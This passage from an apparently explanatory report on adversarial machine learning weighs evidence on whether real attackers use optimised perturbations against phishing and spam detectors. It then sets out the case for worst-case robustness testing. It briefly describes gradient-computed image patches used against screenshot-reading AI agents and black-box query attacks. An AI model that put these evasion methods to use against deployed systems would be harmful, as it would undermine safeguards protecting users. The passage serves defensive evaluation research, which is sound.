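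The study is good evidence that simple edits are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that attackers don't use optimised perturbations. The sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would miss a perturbation that made the detector confidently wrong. The researchers also judged the pages by eye, and they acknowledge that they can't be certain how an attacker made a given image.

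The same paper describes how Facebook fights spam, which shows why some black-box attacks would be hard to carry out. Before Facebook's content classifiers make a decision, other checks look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity. The check for automated behaviour could block an attack that sends thousands of slightly different images in a short time. The attacker usually can't tell which check caused the block, and the system may respond differently to the same image another time. A test that returns the model's probabilities after every query therefore gives the attacker much more information than this system would.

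Query counts can also be a misleading measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, four teams got every page past every detector. The winning team had two people, used 320 queries and finished on day 42. The third-place contestant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The difference in days overstates the difference in work, because the winners waited to see how their rivals did, but the contest's ranking did not include working time.

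*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Among other problems, it notes that some of the attacks would not achieve a real attacker's goals and that some were demonstrations by academics with no malicious purpose. Such demonstrations can show that an attack is possible, but not that criminals use it.

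*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense* (2026) both repeat that nobody has identified a real attacker who used gradients, but both cite Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so they add little new evidence about incidents. The 2022 findings may not hold for newer systems. The screenshot-reading agents described earlier ran on openly available models, so an attacker could compute gradients on their own computer and post the resulting patch as a picture. Researchers carried out those attacks, but they didn't need the secret access that computing gradients for the phishing detector would have required.

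### The case for worst-case tests

A test can be useful even if no attacker would use its method. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons to study defences: to stop real attackers, to find out how a model behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machines still are from human abilities. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both this paper and the critique by Gilmer and colleagues.

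The worst-case argument is that random testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attack searches for failures deliberately, so it may find one quickly. If a strong attack finds none, Carlini and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that random events won't cause one either. That seems fair for changes within the tested range, but a small L∞ budget doesn't cover a fallen stop sign or a muddy camera lens.

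*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) makes a similar case for testing self-driving cars against worst-case inputs, even if nobody expects an attacker to cause a crash. When robustness can't be proved, adversarial examples still give a lower bound on the model's errors. But *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that a test with a fixed attack is useful only to the extent that the attack would find adversarial examples if they existed. A tight time limit therefore makes little sense for this kind of testing.

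Carlini and colleagues accept that norm limits are "highly limited" as a description of real threats. They defend them by arguing that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too, since a less restricted attacker could also make the small changes. But this only follows if the attacker can get those changes to the model, which isn't possible if rounding undoes them or if the attacker can only put stickers on a road sign. Checking that adversarial examples still work as whole-number images therefore makes the argument considerably stronger for systems that accept image files.

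An attacker also doesn't need gradients to search. In response to the objection that real attackers don't compute them, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. Such an attacker would probably need more attempts, but far less knowledge of the model.

### Matching the constraints to the purpose

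Carlini and colleagues say that the reason for a test should determine its method. For the constraints in this report, that suggests the following choices:

| Purpose | Pixel values | Time or query limit | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the distance to the decision boundary | in range, fractions allowed | as generous as possible | report the smallest change found |
| Find a model's worst errors on stored images | in range and whole | as generous as possible | small enough that the correct answer stays the same |
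| Estimate the risk to a particular service | whatever its files can hold | what a real attacker could afford | limited only if the attacker needs to be subtle |
| Compare attacks with each other | the same for all | the same for all | the same norm and budgets for all |

The third row also requires information that an image benchmark can't supply, such as what attackers stand to gain and what other methods they have. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend estimating the costs to both attacker and defender before deciding whether a defence is worthwhile. They think it reasonable for companies to deal with more common threats first, but they don't object to research on attackers with perfect knowledge.

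In a section of the 2018 critique that gives his own view, Goodfellow argues that it is usually too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate normally and 5% accurate under attack, while a hardened model scores 87% and 45%. If a share p of all inputs comes from attackers, the overall accuracies are

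ordinary: 95 − 90p

hardened: 87 − 42p

The hardened model is better when p is above 8/48, or about 17%. In a real comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one hardened model was better when attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure applies only to attackers who use the tested method, a ten-step attack with an L∞ limit, and only if every error is equally serious.
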